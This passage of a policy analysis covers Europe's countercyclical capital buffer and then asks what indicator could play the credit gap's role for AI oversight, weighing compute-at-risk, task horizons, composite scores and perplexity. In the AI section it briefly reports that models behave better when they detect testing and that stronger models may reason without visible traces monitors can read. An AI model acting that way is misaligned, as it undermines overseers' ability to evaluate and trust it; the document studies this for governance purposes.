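The first explanation is inaction bias, the tendency to delay a measure when its drawbacks are immediate and visible and its benefits are later and uncertain. Edge and Liang call it "policy inertia" and note that many people gain from a credit boom while it lasts. *Effect of the countercyclical capital buffer on firm loans* (Kerola and Norring, 2025) found that the buffer in Germany reduced credit to small and medium-sized companies and made it more expensive, but did not affect large companies. Business owners who are refused loans are likely to complain to ministers, and the buffer's benefit is harder to show because nobody can identify a bank that would have failed without it.

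The effect of committee design is the best evidence for this explanation. Two countries with the same credit growth should need roughly the same buffer, however many agencies sit on the committee. If the larger committee acts less often, doubts about the gap are unlikely to be the reason. The difference between bank regulators and other decision-makers also supports this explanation, though it could also arise because regulators are more used to judging individual banks than the whole economy.

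But inaction bias doesn't explain why so many authorities went above the guide. The Swedish and Czech authorities could have pointed to their negative gaps and done nothing. Instead, they raised the buffer and had to explain why they had set aside the official indicator. Their choice makes more sense if they thought the gap was wrong, as it may well have been while the previous boom was still keeping the trend high. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has warned that following the gap too strictly could lead supervisors to activate the buffer too late or not at all.

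The gap is also hard to use in real time. Quast calculated that revisions change its sign 37% of the time, so credit that first appeared to be above trend may turn out to have been below it. Revisions would often have changed the size of the recommended buffer too. An authority that followed every reading would sometimes have had to tell banks that the previous year's increase was based on a mistaken estimate.

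Uncertainty about the economy is another reason for caution. Economists have many models of how capital requirements affect lending and output, and a rule that is ideal in one model may do harm in another. Hecker and co-authors (2024) looked for buffer rules that are robust across many models and found that these rules respond only moderately.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let *k* be the number of points by which the authority raises the buffer for each point of gap. In one model the best value is 0.3, and the cost of missing it is (k − 0.3)². In the other the best value is 0.1, but mistakes are four times as costly, so the cost is 4(k − 0.1)². If the authority thinks the models equally likely, it should minimise the sum:

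(k − 0.3)² + 4(k − 0.1)²

The answer is k = 0.14. This is less than half the best response under the first model and below 0.2, the average for the two models. The authority leans towards the weaker response because a strong one would do a lot of damage if the second model were right.

This argument supports a small response to the gap, but not ignoring it. Restraint could explain why an authority moves its buffer by half as much as the guide. It would explain estimated responses close to zero only if authorities were also relying on other indicators or the guide gave them almost nothing to respond to. Both were partly true in Europe.

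The evidence suggests that distrust of the gap is a better explanation than inaction bias for why the gap had so little influence on regulators' decisions. Inaction bias seems to better explain why some countries acted less than others with similar credit growth. The many authorities that kept the buffer at zero while their gaps were negative are hard to classify, because an authority that was reluctant to act and one that trusted the gap would both have done this.

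The most informative cases would be quarters in which the guide was above zero and the authority did not act. If house prices, credit growth and lending standards also indicated rising risk, distrust of the gap would be a weak reason for not acting. If they did not, or if the authority had tightened another rule, as Australia did, keeping the buffer at zero could have been reasonable. Researchers would need the figures officials had at the time, since later revisions can make a sensible decision look careless.

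Elections could provide another test. Credit data are no less reliable before a vote, so if authorities with the same data raised the buffer less often in election years, politics would be the likely reason. Researchers can also compare advice with decisions in countries where one body advises and another decides. In the period that Edge and Liang studied, Norway's central bank published its advice on the buffer and the finance ministry set the rate. If ministries in such systems regularly set lower rates than advised, or adopted the advised rates later, that would be fairly direct evidence of inaction bias.

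An authority could also make its motives easier to judge by announcing in advance which indicators it trusts more than the gap and what levels would lead it to act. If those indicators reached the announced levels and it still waited, it could no longer explain the delay by saying it distrusts the gap.

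## What happened when a shock came without warning?

The pandemic that reached Europe in early 2020 was not caused by a credit boom, so no one could have predicted it from the credit-to-GDP gap or any other credit indicator. The only countercyclical buffers banks could draw on were those already in force, and in most of Europe these were small or zero. Many authorities have since decided to keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times, so that banks have some protection when a crisis is not foreseen.

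### Releases and cancelled increases

Eight of the countries that Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer compared had announced rates of 2% or more by the end of 2019. Almost all the countries with a positive rate lowered it when the pandemic struck, the first time that several countries had released the buffer together. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero, the largest cut in Risk.net's *Six countries slash countercyclical buffers*, and Ireland and Lithuania cut theirs from 1% to zero. The Bank of England (2020) made the same cut on 11 March and said no new increase would take effect before March 2022.

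Other authorities had announced increases that were not yet in force. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, had announced the country's first positive rate in 2019, a buffer of 0.25% from 1 July 2020. It withdrew the increase before that date, so the German rate in force never left zero. The ECB's *Macroprudential policy measures* (2020) records three similar cancellations in the euro area, and Britain dropped a planned increase too:

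| Country | Rate in force in early 2020 | Cancelled rate | Date it was due | Rate after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0% | 0.5% | 1 July 2020 | 0% |
| France | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2 April 2020 | 0% |
| Germany | 0% | 0.25% | 1 July 2020 | 0% |
| Slovakia | 1.5% | 2% | 1 August 2020 | 1% |
| Britain | 1% | 2% | December 2020 | 0% |

The notice period did the most damage in Britain, where the buffer would have been twice as large by the end of the year. It made little difference in Germany. Even if BaFin had acted a year earlier, German banks would have had only 0.25% of risk-weighted assets to release. The larger problem was that BaFin had started so late and set such a low rate. Luxembourg, by contrast, kept its plan to raise the rate from 0.25% to 0.5% in January 2021.

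Slovakia delayed cutting its buffer until it knew what dividends the large local banks would pay, because capital paid out as dividends cannot support lending. The Czech central bank cited dividend restrictions as a reason for cutting its buffer only partially. Norway, Iceland, Ireland and Britain also issued recommendations or rules against payouts around the time they released their buffers.

Britain had cancelled an increase once before. In March 2016 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the rate to 0.5%, effective from 29 March 2017. On 1 July, eight days after the referendum on leaving the European Union, it cut the rate back to zero. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016) estimates that the cut reduced banks' required buffers by £5.7 billion and raised their capacity to lend by up to £150 billion.

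The 0.5% requirement was still nine months from taking effect, so releasing it could help banks immediately only because supervisors already made many of them hold other buffers against the same risks. Supervisors had planned to lower these buffers once the 0.5% rate came in, and the committee asked them to do it at once. Three-quarters of banks, with 90% of lending to the British economy, immediately gained room to lend. The remaining banks escaped a future increase but had no more room than before.

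### How much there was to release

At the end of 2019, the countercyclical buffer across the EU was 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, out of total buffers of 4.0%, according to the European Central Bank and European Systemic Risk Board report *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025). Banks could draw on the rest, but authorities could not release most of it.

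In the euro area, relief measures freed €140 billion of bank capital at the start of the pandemic. Releases of the countercyclical buffer supplied €12 billion, less than a tenth of the total, and releases of other system-wide buffers supplied about €8 billion. Most of the rest came from supervisors relaxing what they expected of individual banks. Regulators had designed the countercyclical buffer for such a shock, but it contributed little because so few countries had built it up beforehand.

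The Bank of England's estimates of lending capacity are upper limits. The Bank calculated that the 2020 release would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times banks' net lending to them in 2019. In the 2016 estimate, each £100 of new lending uses only £3.80 of freed capital. Banks can reach these limits only if they lose none of the freed capital, pay none of it out, keep none as a precaution and find enough creditworthy borrowers.

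### Did the release keep credit flowing?

When the pandemic began, European banks faced different buffer rates depending on where their borrowers lived. Dursun-de Neef and colleagues (2023) used these differences in *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply* to study bank lending. Banks with higher buffer rates lent less than others in the first quarter of 2020, but this difference disappeared from the second quarter, after authorities released the buffers. They estimate that the release raised the average bank's lending by about 5.6 percentage points in relative terms.

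The timing makes this fairly good evidence. If caution alone explained why banks with high buffers lent less, their lending should have stayed low after the release. But governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were offering cheap funding in the same months, and either could have helped some banks more than others.

Jude and Levieuge (2024), in *Doubling Down*, compared lending rates in countries that released the buffer with those in countries that did not, at a time when many central banks were also cutting interest rates. For each percentage point of buffer released, interest rates on loans to companies fell by about 11 basis points more, or €1,100 a year on a loan of €1 million. Jude and Levieuge argue that a release and an interest rate cut together lower lending rates by more than the sum of their separate effects. If so, a release would achieve less in a crisis when the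 central bank cannot cut rates.

*Useful, usable, and used?*, by Mathur, Naylor and Rajan, covers all British mortgages. The government's guarantee schemes did not apply to these loans, so guarantees are less of a problem for its results. It found that banks with less spare capital did more to defend it during the pandemic. In the euro area, banks with little room above their buffers also cut lending to companies, which could not fully replace the loans elsewhere. The Basel Committee had meant banks to use their buffers in bad times without waiting for permission, but these findings suggest that some banks were reluctant to do so. This strengthens the case for a buffer that authorities can remove, since a bank may be more willing to use capital that no longer counts towards any requirement.

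Even then, the bank must be able to use it. In *The impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on credit*, Bedayo and Galan examined 170 banks in 25 EU countries and found that the buffer's effects on lending depend heavily on how much capital a bank has. Other rules can also prevent a bank from using the buffer, because the same equity counts towards several requirements. One of these is the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, regardless of their risk.

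A hypothetical mortgage bank has total assets of 300, risk-weighted assets of 100 and equity of 9.5. With the buffer at 2.5%, the risk-weighted rules require all 9.5 of that equity. A full release lowers this requirement to 7, but the leverage rule still requires equity of 3% of total assets, or 9. The bank can therefore use only 0.5, one-fifth of the 2.5 released.

Together, the studies make it likely that the releases helped. They compare banks or countries with one another, so they do not measure how much the releases increased total lending by Europe's banks. They also cover a crisis in which the feared loan losses mostly did not occur. Denmark released its buffer in March 2020, found no sign that banks were short of capital to lend, and rebuilt the rate to 2.5% between September 2022 and March 2023. Its authorities then revised how they decide on a release and now give more weight to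 actual loan losses, low earnings and shrinking capital margins.

### A buffer for ordinary times

A positive neutral rate is a buffer rate above zero that applies when system-wide risks are neither low nor high. Credit then grows sustainably, property prices rise moderately and banks make profits. The rate is part of the existing countercyclical buffer, which the authority starts to build without waiting for signs of excess credit.

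Building the buffer in a quiet year largely removes the timing problem, because the whole response time passes before the next shock. The protection is then in place whether that shock is a credit bust, a pandemic or a war. The authority still has to choose when to start, and fifteen countries told the ECB and the ESRB that the state of their banks was among the main conditions for doing so. This is easier to judge than whether a crisis is coming, because the authority can see from banks' accounts whether they are profitable and have capital to spare.

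Britain adopted the approach first, in 2016. Lithuania followed in 2017, partly because the gap and other credit indicators conflicted. Denmark moved to an early build-up the same year, Ireland in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019. Most of the others acted after the pandemic. By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had such a policy. The number was still 17 in November 2025, including ten countries in the euro area. Hong Kong and Australia also have one.

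The 17 countries use the idea in different ways:

| Policy | Countries |
|---|---|
| Target of 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden |
| Target of 1.5% | Ireland |
| Target of 1% | Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Spain |
| Target below 1% | Greece (0.5%), Portugal (0.75%) |
| Minimum rate, with no fixed target | Cyprus (0.5%), Iceland (2%) |
| Early, gradual increases, with no fixed target | Denmark, Norway |

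Most countries with a positive neutral rate build up to it in steps. Spain, for example, announced 0.5% from October 2025 and 1% from October 2026. In a crisis, the authority can cut below the neutral rate if banks are making losses or restricting credit. If risks merely fade after a boom, it is expected to cut only to the neutral rate.

In the ECB/ESRB survey, 17 countries gave uncertainty about the level of risk as a reason for such a policy, and 17 wanted to be sure of acting in time. Only two cited inaction bias. These answers fit the earlier evidence that authorities distrusted the gap, but few officials would admit in a survey that they tend to put off unpopular decisions. Denmark was unusual in saying openly that its 2017 reform was partly meant to reduce inaction bias.

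### How high should the neutral rate be?

Authorities mostly set the neutral rate using past bank losses or stress tests, along with their own judgement. The Dutch central bank, for example, calculated how much capital would have covered its banks' accumulated losses from 2007 to 2016. Ireland, Lithuania and Portugal estimate how much capital banks would lose in a fairly mild downturn, because the neutral rate is meant for shocks that arrive when risks are ordinary. Spain simulates domestic and foreign shocks at three levels of severity, and based its neutral rate on the mild ones.

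*Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data* (Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that ECB economists have developed for the euro area as a whole.

The "risk-to-buffer" method is based on the observation that the same shock does more harm when the financial system is fragile. A model estimates how far GDP falls after a shock at different levels of system-wide risk. From these results, the economists calculate that banks would need a buffer of 1.3% of risk-weighted assets at the median level of risk. They can repeat the calculation for the current level of risk and treat anything above 1.3% as the cyclical part of the buffer. For example, if a high-risk scenario required 2.1%, the cyclical part would be 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8 points.

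The "losses-to-buffer" method uses banks' past results to separate losses linked to the financial cycle from losses with other causes, which the neutral rate is meant to cover. A buffer of 1.1% would be enough for all but the worst 25% of outcomes, and 1.8% for all but the worst 10%. Modelling cannot show which of these is right, because the choice depends on how much safety the authority wants.

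Caccavaio and colleagues add a method based on the EU's regular bank stress tests. They estimate how strongly banks' capital ratios respond in those tests to unemployment, GDP, house prices and other variables. They then apply these responses to a milder scenario, built from what typically happened in the three years after crises that began in an ordinary phase of the cycle. The results are close to those of the other two methods and to the rates countries have chosen.

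The result depends heavily on the scenario, which makes the agreement less reassuring. In their estimates, one more percentage point of unemployment raises the neutral rate by about 0.3 points, and a house price index one point lower raises it by about 0.1. An economist who assumed 2 points more unemployment and house prices 5 points lower would add 2 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.1 points, more than the whole neutral rate in the seven countries that chose 1%. The methods support a rate between 1% and 2% but can't narrow it much further.

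### The case against

Banks must hold the extra capital through many years without a shock, and the yearly cost depends on how long the rate is in force. In a hypothetical 20-year cycle under the original approach, the buffer is 2.5% for five years and zero for the other fifteen, so it averages 0.63%. If the authority adds a neutral rate of 1% in thirteen of those fifteen years and leaves the buffer at zero for two years after the crisis, the peak is still 2.5%, but the average roughly doubles to 1.28%.

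At Drehmann and Tsatsaronis's figure of 0.1 to 0.2% of GDP for each point of capital, the extra cost would be roughly 0.07 to 0.13% of GDP. In return, banks have a buffer that can be released in 18 years out of 20 instead of five. That seems worth the cost for a country that often suffers shocks from abroad, and twelve of the countries in the ECB/ESRB survey gave exposure to such shocks as a reason for a neutral rate. The benefit is less clearly worth the cost where banks already hold far more capital than the rules require.

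Seventeen countries reported some analysis of the buffer's costs and benefits, but only seven used a model, and countries considered most of the costs they named impossible to quantify. Supporters reply that the cost is low if the authority begins building the buffer while banks are profitable and have capital to spare, and that a gradual start avoids a large and sudden increase later. Both replies are plausible, but they concern the cost of building the buffer and do not answer the complaint about holding it for years.

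A second objection is that a buffer that is nearly always on is hard to tell apart from a permanent requirement. Estonia intends to keep its 1% buffer except during crises and the recovery from them, and Poland will go below its neutral rate only in a crisis. The EU has a separate systemic risk buffer, which authorities can use against risks that other rules miss. Italy chose that buffer instead of a neutral rate. Its central bank argues that EU law would need to be clearer before authorities used the countercyclical buffer against shocks unrelated to the credit cycle. It also likes that the systemic risk buffer can be built without the usual year's notice.

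Countries disagree about whether the two buffers overlap. About 70% of those without a neutral rate saw a possible overlap with other requirements, compared with about 25% of those with one. Some countries avoided the problem by replacing one buffer with another. The Netherlands had a systemic risk buffer of 3% for its three largest banks, removed it during the pandemic and later introduced a countercyclical buffer of 2% in its place. Estonia made a similar exchange. But in 14 of the 17 countries, introducing the neutral rate raised total requirements.

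The buffer therefore differs from a permanent requirement almost entirely in that it can be released. If banks expect the authority to restore the rate soon after a crisis, they have little reason to lend out the freed capital, and the buffer becomes permanent in practice. For this reason, Sweden's authorities stress that the buffer should be rebuilt slowly. Denmark waited two and a half years after the release before its first increase, but then returned the rate to 2.5% within three quarters, which may make its banks more cautious next time.

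The third worry is that authorities will add the neutral rate to the buffer they would have set in a boom anyway. Most countries told the ECB and the ESRB that they would instead start building the buffer earlier and raise it to the same peak. Poland's authorities treat the neutral rate as cover for risks they cannot yet see in the data, and say that adding it to the cyclical buffer would count those risks twice.

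These are statements of intent, and no country has yet had a neutral rate in place for a full credit cycle. The promise is also hard to check. Estonia and Latvia define their buffer as a fixed base plus a cyclical part, and an outsider cannot know how large the cyclical part would have been without the base. A high neutral rate leaves little room below 2.5%, the highest rate that other countries must enforce. Sweden, with a neutral rate of 2%, says it does not regard 2.5% as a ceiling. Latvia chose 1% partly to leave itself more room.

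### Where the regime stands

European law still gives the gap more prominence than most authorities give it in practice. Most countries in the ECB/ESRB survey wanted legislators to reduce its role and make clear that authorities may act early. Seven countries saw legal uncertainty as an obstacle to a neutral rate. Spain worked around this uncertainty by describing ordinary times as a period of "standard" cyclical risk, so its central bank could say the buffer addressed an existing risk.

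In December 2025 the ECB's Governing Council proposed a larger simplification that would merge the EU's capital buffers into two, only one of which authorities could release in bad times. This could end much of the argument about overlap, because a single releasable buffer could cover both credit booms and shocks from outside. The change would need new EU legislation.

Authorities with a neutral rate still have to judge the credit cycle when they set the buffer above it. The Czech National Bank raised its buffer by a quarter of a point in June 2026, and RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* lists strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices as the reasons. The central bank has since left the rate at 1.5%, half a point above its neutral rate. With the usual twelve months' notice, the increase will not take effect until mid-2027. If a shock comes before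 then, the central bank will have 1.25% to release.

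## What could serve as the credit gap for AI?

No AI indicator has a track record like that of the credit-to-GDP gap. The most direct proposal for one has not been put into practice, and the measures researchers already track all fall short on at least one point that mattered in banking. A composite of benchmark scores comes closest, but nobody knows what score should count as a warning.

### What an indicator needs

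The Basel Committee's reasons for choosing credit and rejecting other indicators apply fairly well to AI. An indicator has to move early, because safeguards take time to build. Its readings should also change little when the data are later corrected. Revisions to the credit gap were often about as large as the gap itself, which gave authorities a good reason to distrust it.

An indicator needs broad coverage because people move activity to where it isn't measured. The committee counted bonds and non-bank loans so that banks could not lower the ratio by selling mortgages to a fund. An AI developer could similarly avoid a narrow indicator by shifting effort from one stage of training to another, or by keeping its strongest model in-house.

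The indicator also needs a clear link to the harm. German banks lost money abroad, so domestic credit gave regulators no warning. Finally, choosing a threshold requires past cases. The best-known test of the credit gap used 36 banking crises.

### Mehta's compute-at-risk

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six Basel III mechanisms, including the countercyclical buffer, to the models that developers run inside their own companies. Instead of holding capital, developers would have to adopt safeguards such as more testing, independent audits, network isolation and slower deployment.

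The counterpart to risk-weighted assets is effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen in the sector so far. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. A powerful model with no outside connections would otherwise score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for models above a certain capability.

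Mehta's worked example is an invented research agent, Model X, with about 400 users inside one company. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agent has broad access to tools, which gives it an autonomy of 0.70. It also writes to a pipeline that feeds other software, which raises its reach to 0.15:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the assessor uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. Model X falls in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, only because its developer withheld information. This is one of the proposal's best features, because it penalizes secrecy.

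Two further metrics show whether the safeguards match the risk. The first counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. The developer's own team worked 1,200 hours, which count as 360 because the team has little independence. Outside contractors add 196 weighted hours and a government institute adds 32, for a total of 588, below the floor of 1,000. The second metric measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the floor of 0.75. The developer would have to cut the agent's link to the pipeline, stop adding users and tools, and accept an independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative.

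### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta's Capability Surge Index would take the place of the credit gap. It measures the recent rate of change of total ECAR across the leading developers. If the total rose from 4 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ in a quarter, the rate would be 25% a quarter. Mehta would measure it over weeks to a few quarters, because AI capabilities change much faster than credit. As under guided discretion, a public coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but would keep the final decision.

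Two faster signals supplement this rate. One is whether models cross thresholds in dangerous-capability evaluations, and the other is how fast scores rise on standard tests of AI agents. The slow measure sets the base level of safeguards, and a fast signal can tighten them immediately. If a model crosses a cyberattack threshold in the first week of a quarter, controls tighten that week, even if total ECAR has barely moved. Mehta hopes the slow measure will make the system harder to game and the fast signals will catch sudden jumps.

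Mehta gives no formula for combining the three inputs and no level at which the index should lead to stricter safeguards. The paper also contains no empirical test, so the index's rates of false alarms and missed crises are unknown.

One weakness, visible without any data, is that a model's ECAR can fall when a rival builds a more autonomous system. If the rival's system is 50% more autonomous than the previous leader, the scale is reset to the new leader and the upper estimate of Model X's autonomy falls from 0.85 to 0.57. Model X's ECAR drops to about 4.3 × 10²⁵ and it leaves the strictest tier, although the model is unchanged and the sector as a whole has become riskier.

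This re-anchoring is a serious flaw in an index of growth, although Mehta counts it as an advantage because the scale keeps up with the sector. The most autonomous system always scores 1 for autonomy and the most widely deployed always scores 1 for reach, so only compute can raise the top of the range. A fixed scale would solve this, though assessors would have to extend it as models improved.

### Measures that already exist

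These are rough ratings of the main alternatives:

| Indicator | Moves early | Stable when revised | Hard to evade | Linked to harm | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly | No | Weakly | Long |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Often late | Depends on testing method | Partly | Strongly | Very short |
| Length of tasks completed | Yes | Changes with the task set | Fairly | Moderately | Short |
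| Composite capability index | Yes | Changes with the models chosen | Fairly | Moderately | Since 2022 |
| Perplexity | Earliest after compute | Uncertain | No | Weakly | Since 2022 |

An advantage of training compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. But better algorithms have weakened the link between compute and capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That includes models that advanced the frontier. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in their frontier AI laws, so a trigger at that level would miss some of the models it is meant to cover. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

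A broader measure would count all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, including experiments. Deciding what belongs in the total is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the definition must still work when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and they would rather count too much than too little.

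Dangerous-capability evaluations have the clearest link to harm because they test for the abilities people fear. For the same reason, they tend to give warning late. OpenAI's tests didn't show that Astra might have reached the Critical level until the model already existed. Developers can set lower alert thresholds, as Google does, but then they need to know how quickly a model will move from one level to the next.

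Testing can also distort the results. METR notes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and behave better when they do. Measuring a bank's lending does not change it in this way.

### Task length and composite scores

An agent that can work alone for a day can do more, good or bad, than one that fails after ten minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, measures this with a "50% time horizon", the time people typically take to finish tasks that a model completes half the time. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

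That estimate came after METR added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones, which made estimated progress much faster. By February 2026, even the expanded set was becoming too easy to separate the strongest models, so the measure is least precise for the models that matter most. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again warned, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

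Single benchmarks have the same problem. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because some questions contain errors, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

A composite index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones still measure progress once models reach the top scores on older ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the highest score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Anthropic calculates its own version, on which Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scores 179.4 and an internal model from November 2026 scores 186.3. This 6.9-point difference is larger than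 the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so an index limited to released models would lag well behind the strongest existing models.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's version, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so a regulator would need to set the testing conditions itself.

The trend also depends on which models the analyst includes. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. An index of the best score would have made one company's change of methods look like a surge across the sector, and might not have shown Anthropic's speed-up until Anthropic took the lead. Publishing each developer's trend beside the aggregate would solve most of this problem.

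dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores with different selections of models. METR's trend line rises by about 29 points a year. But the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The choice of filter made little difference to the credit gap's warnings. With so few data points, similar choices matter much more here.

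### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

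N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

On OpenAI's test data, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each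 step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has two advantages as an early signal. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, once the model has learned to predict text in pretraining, and models are not about to reach a ceiling on it. However, nobody knows in advance which dangerous abilities will appear at which score.

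Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. This table sets the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

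| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch's index. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued under a perplexity cap. The proportion might be larger at the leading companies if a cap made reinforcement learning their only way forward.

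Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make perplexity look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train on a somewhat different objective, and still have an equally strong product, since customers don't pay for low perplexity. To get a worse score on a composite index, a developer would have to weaken its product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. Perplexity resembles a narrow measure of credit that lenders can reduce without lending less.

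The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four related models, misaligned behaviour decreased with model size, with scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 from smallest to largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also concedes OpenAI's opposite concern, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

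The first two objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity as a hard limit. They are weaker reasons not to use it as one input to a decision, because a developer gains less by distorting a number that triggers nothing automatically. Kaplan himself would keep it for early warning, alongside composite scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Comparing companies would still be difficult, because scores vary with the test data and with how each model divides text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). For instance, Anthropic's losses, which run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its newest internal model, cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's.

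### No crises to learn from

Researchers can debate whether the credit gap's thresholds suit a particular country because they have evidence from dozens of crises. AI has had incidents but no set of comparable disasters, so analysts cannot calculate a missed-crisis rate or a noise-to-signal ratio for any of these indicators.

A few AI disasters would not help much in judging an index. If AI systems caused three serious disasters, an index that catches only 37% of disasters would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even with 36 crises on record, the credit gap's 67% catch rate at the upper threshold is consistent with a true rate from about 51% to 82%.

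The data series are also short. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had to add an older result for GPT-3.5 to extend its index back to March 2022, whereas the bank researchers had credit data from 1960 for some countries.

Mehta adds that an AI developer has no balance sheet of capabilities to audit. A loan appears in both the lender's and the borrower's books, so statisticians can check one against the other, but a training run appears only in the developer's records. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders could not check METR's conclusions.

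AI also has no market price for a developer's risk comparable to the one a bank's bonds provide. This lack would matter more when an authority had to decide whether to relax safeguards than it does for early warning. The credit gap uses no prices, and bond spreads were better at detecting banking stress than at predicting it.

Mehta replies that the proposal borrows Basel's function, not its form, and that pilots would calibrate the metrics and could prove them wrong. One of the gap's two functions was to give everyone the same public starting point. This would transfer easily, because regulators and developers only have to agree on a calculation, but a shared starting point may not achieve much. European authorities' rates barely responded to the buffer guide even though the gap had a tested record, and an untested index would be easier to ignore.

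The credit gap's other function was to help predict crises. No design can guarantee that an AI index would do the same, and Mehta's pilots would reveal little about whether it would. The exercises would simulate events such as a stolen model or a surge at several companies and measure how quickly people respond, but they would not show whether a rise in the index comes before trouble. The proposed trial of ECAR would involve only one developer, too few to test a measure of the whole sector.

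A better test would be to calculate the index for past years and check whether it rose before models crossed danger levels that developers had already defined. These crossings should be much more common than disasters, and OpenAI's finding about Astra would be one of the first. Researchers would need figures for compute, autonomy and reach, which most developers do not publish.

### Would steady fast growth look normal?

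The credit trend absorbs a long boom, so the gap can stay low while debt keeps rising. An AI index that compares growth with its own recent average would do the same, only faster. Take an invented capability index that rises by 4 points a quarter for several years, then by 8:

| Quarter after the speed-up | Growth this quarter | Average of the previous four | Excess growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 4 |
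| Second | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Fifth | 8 | 8 | 0 |

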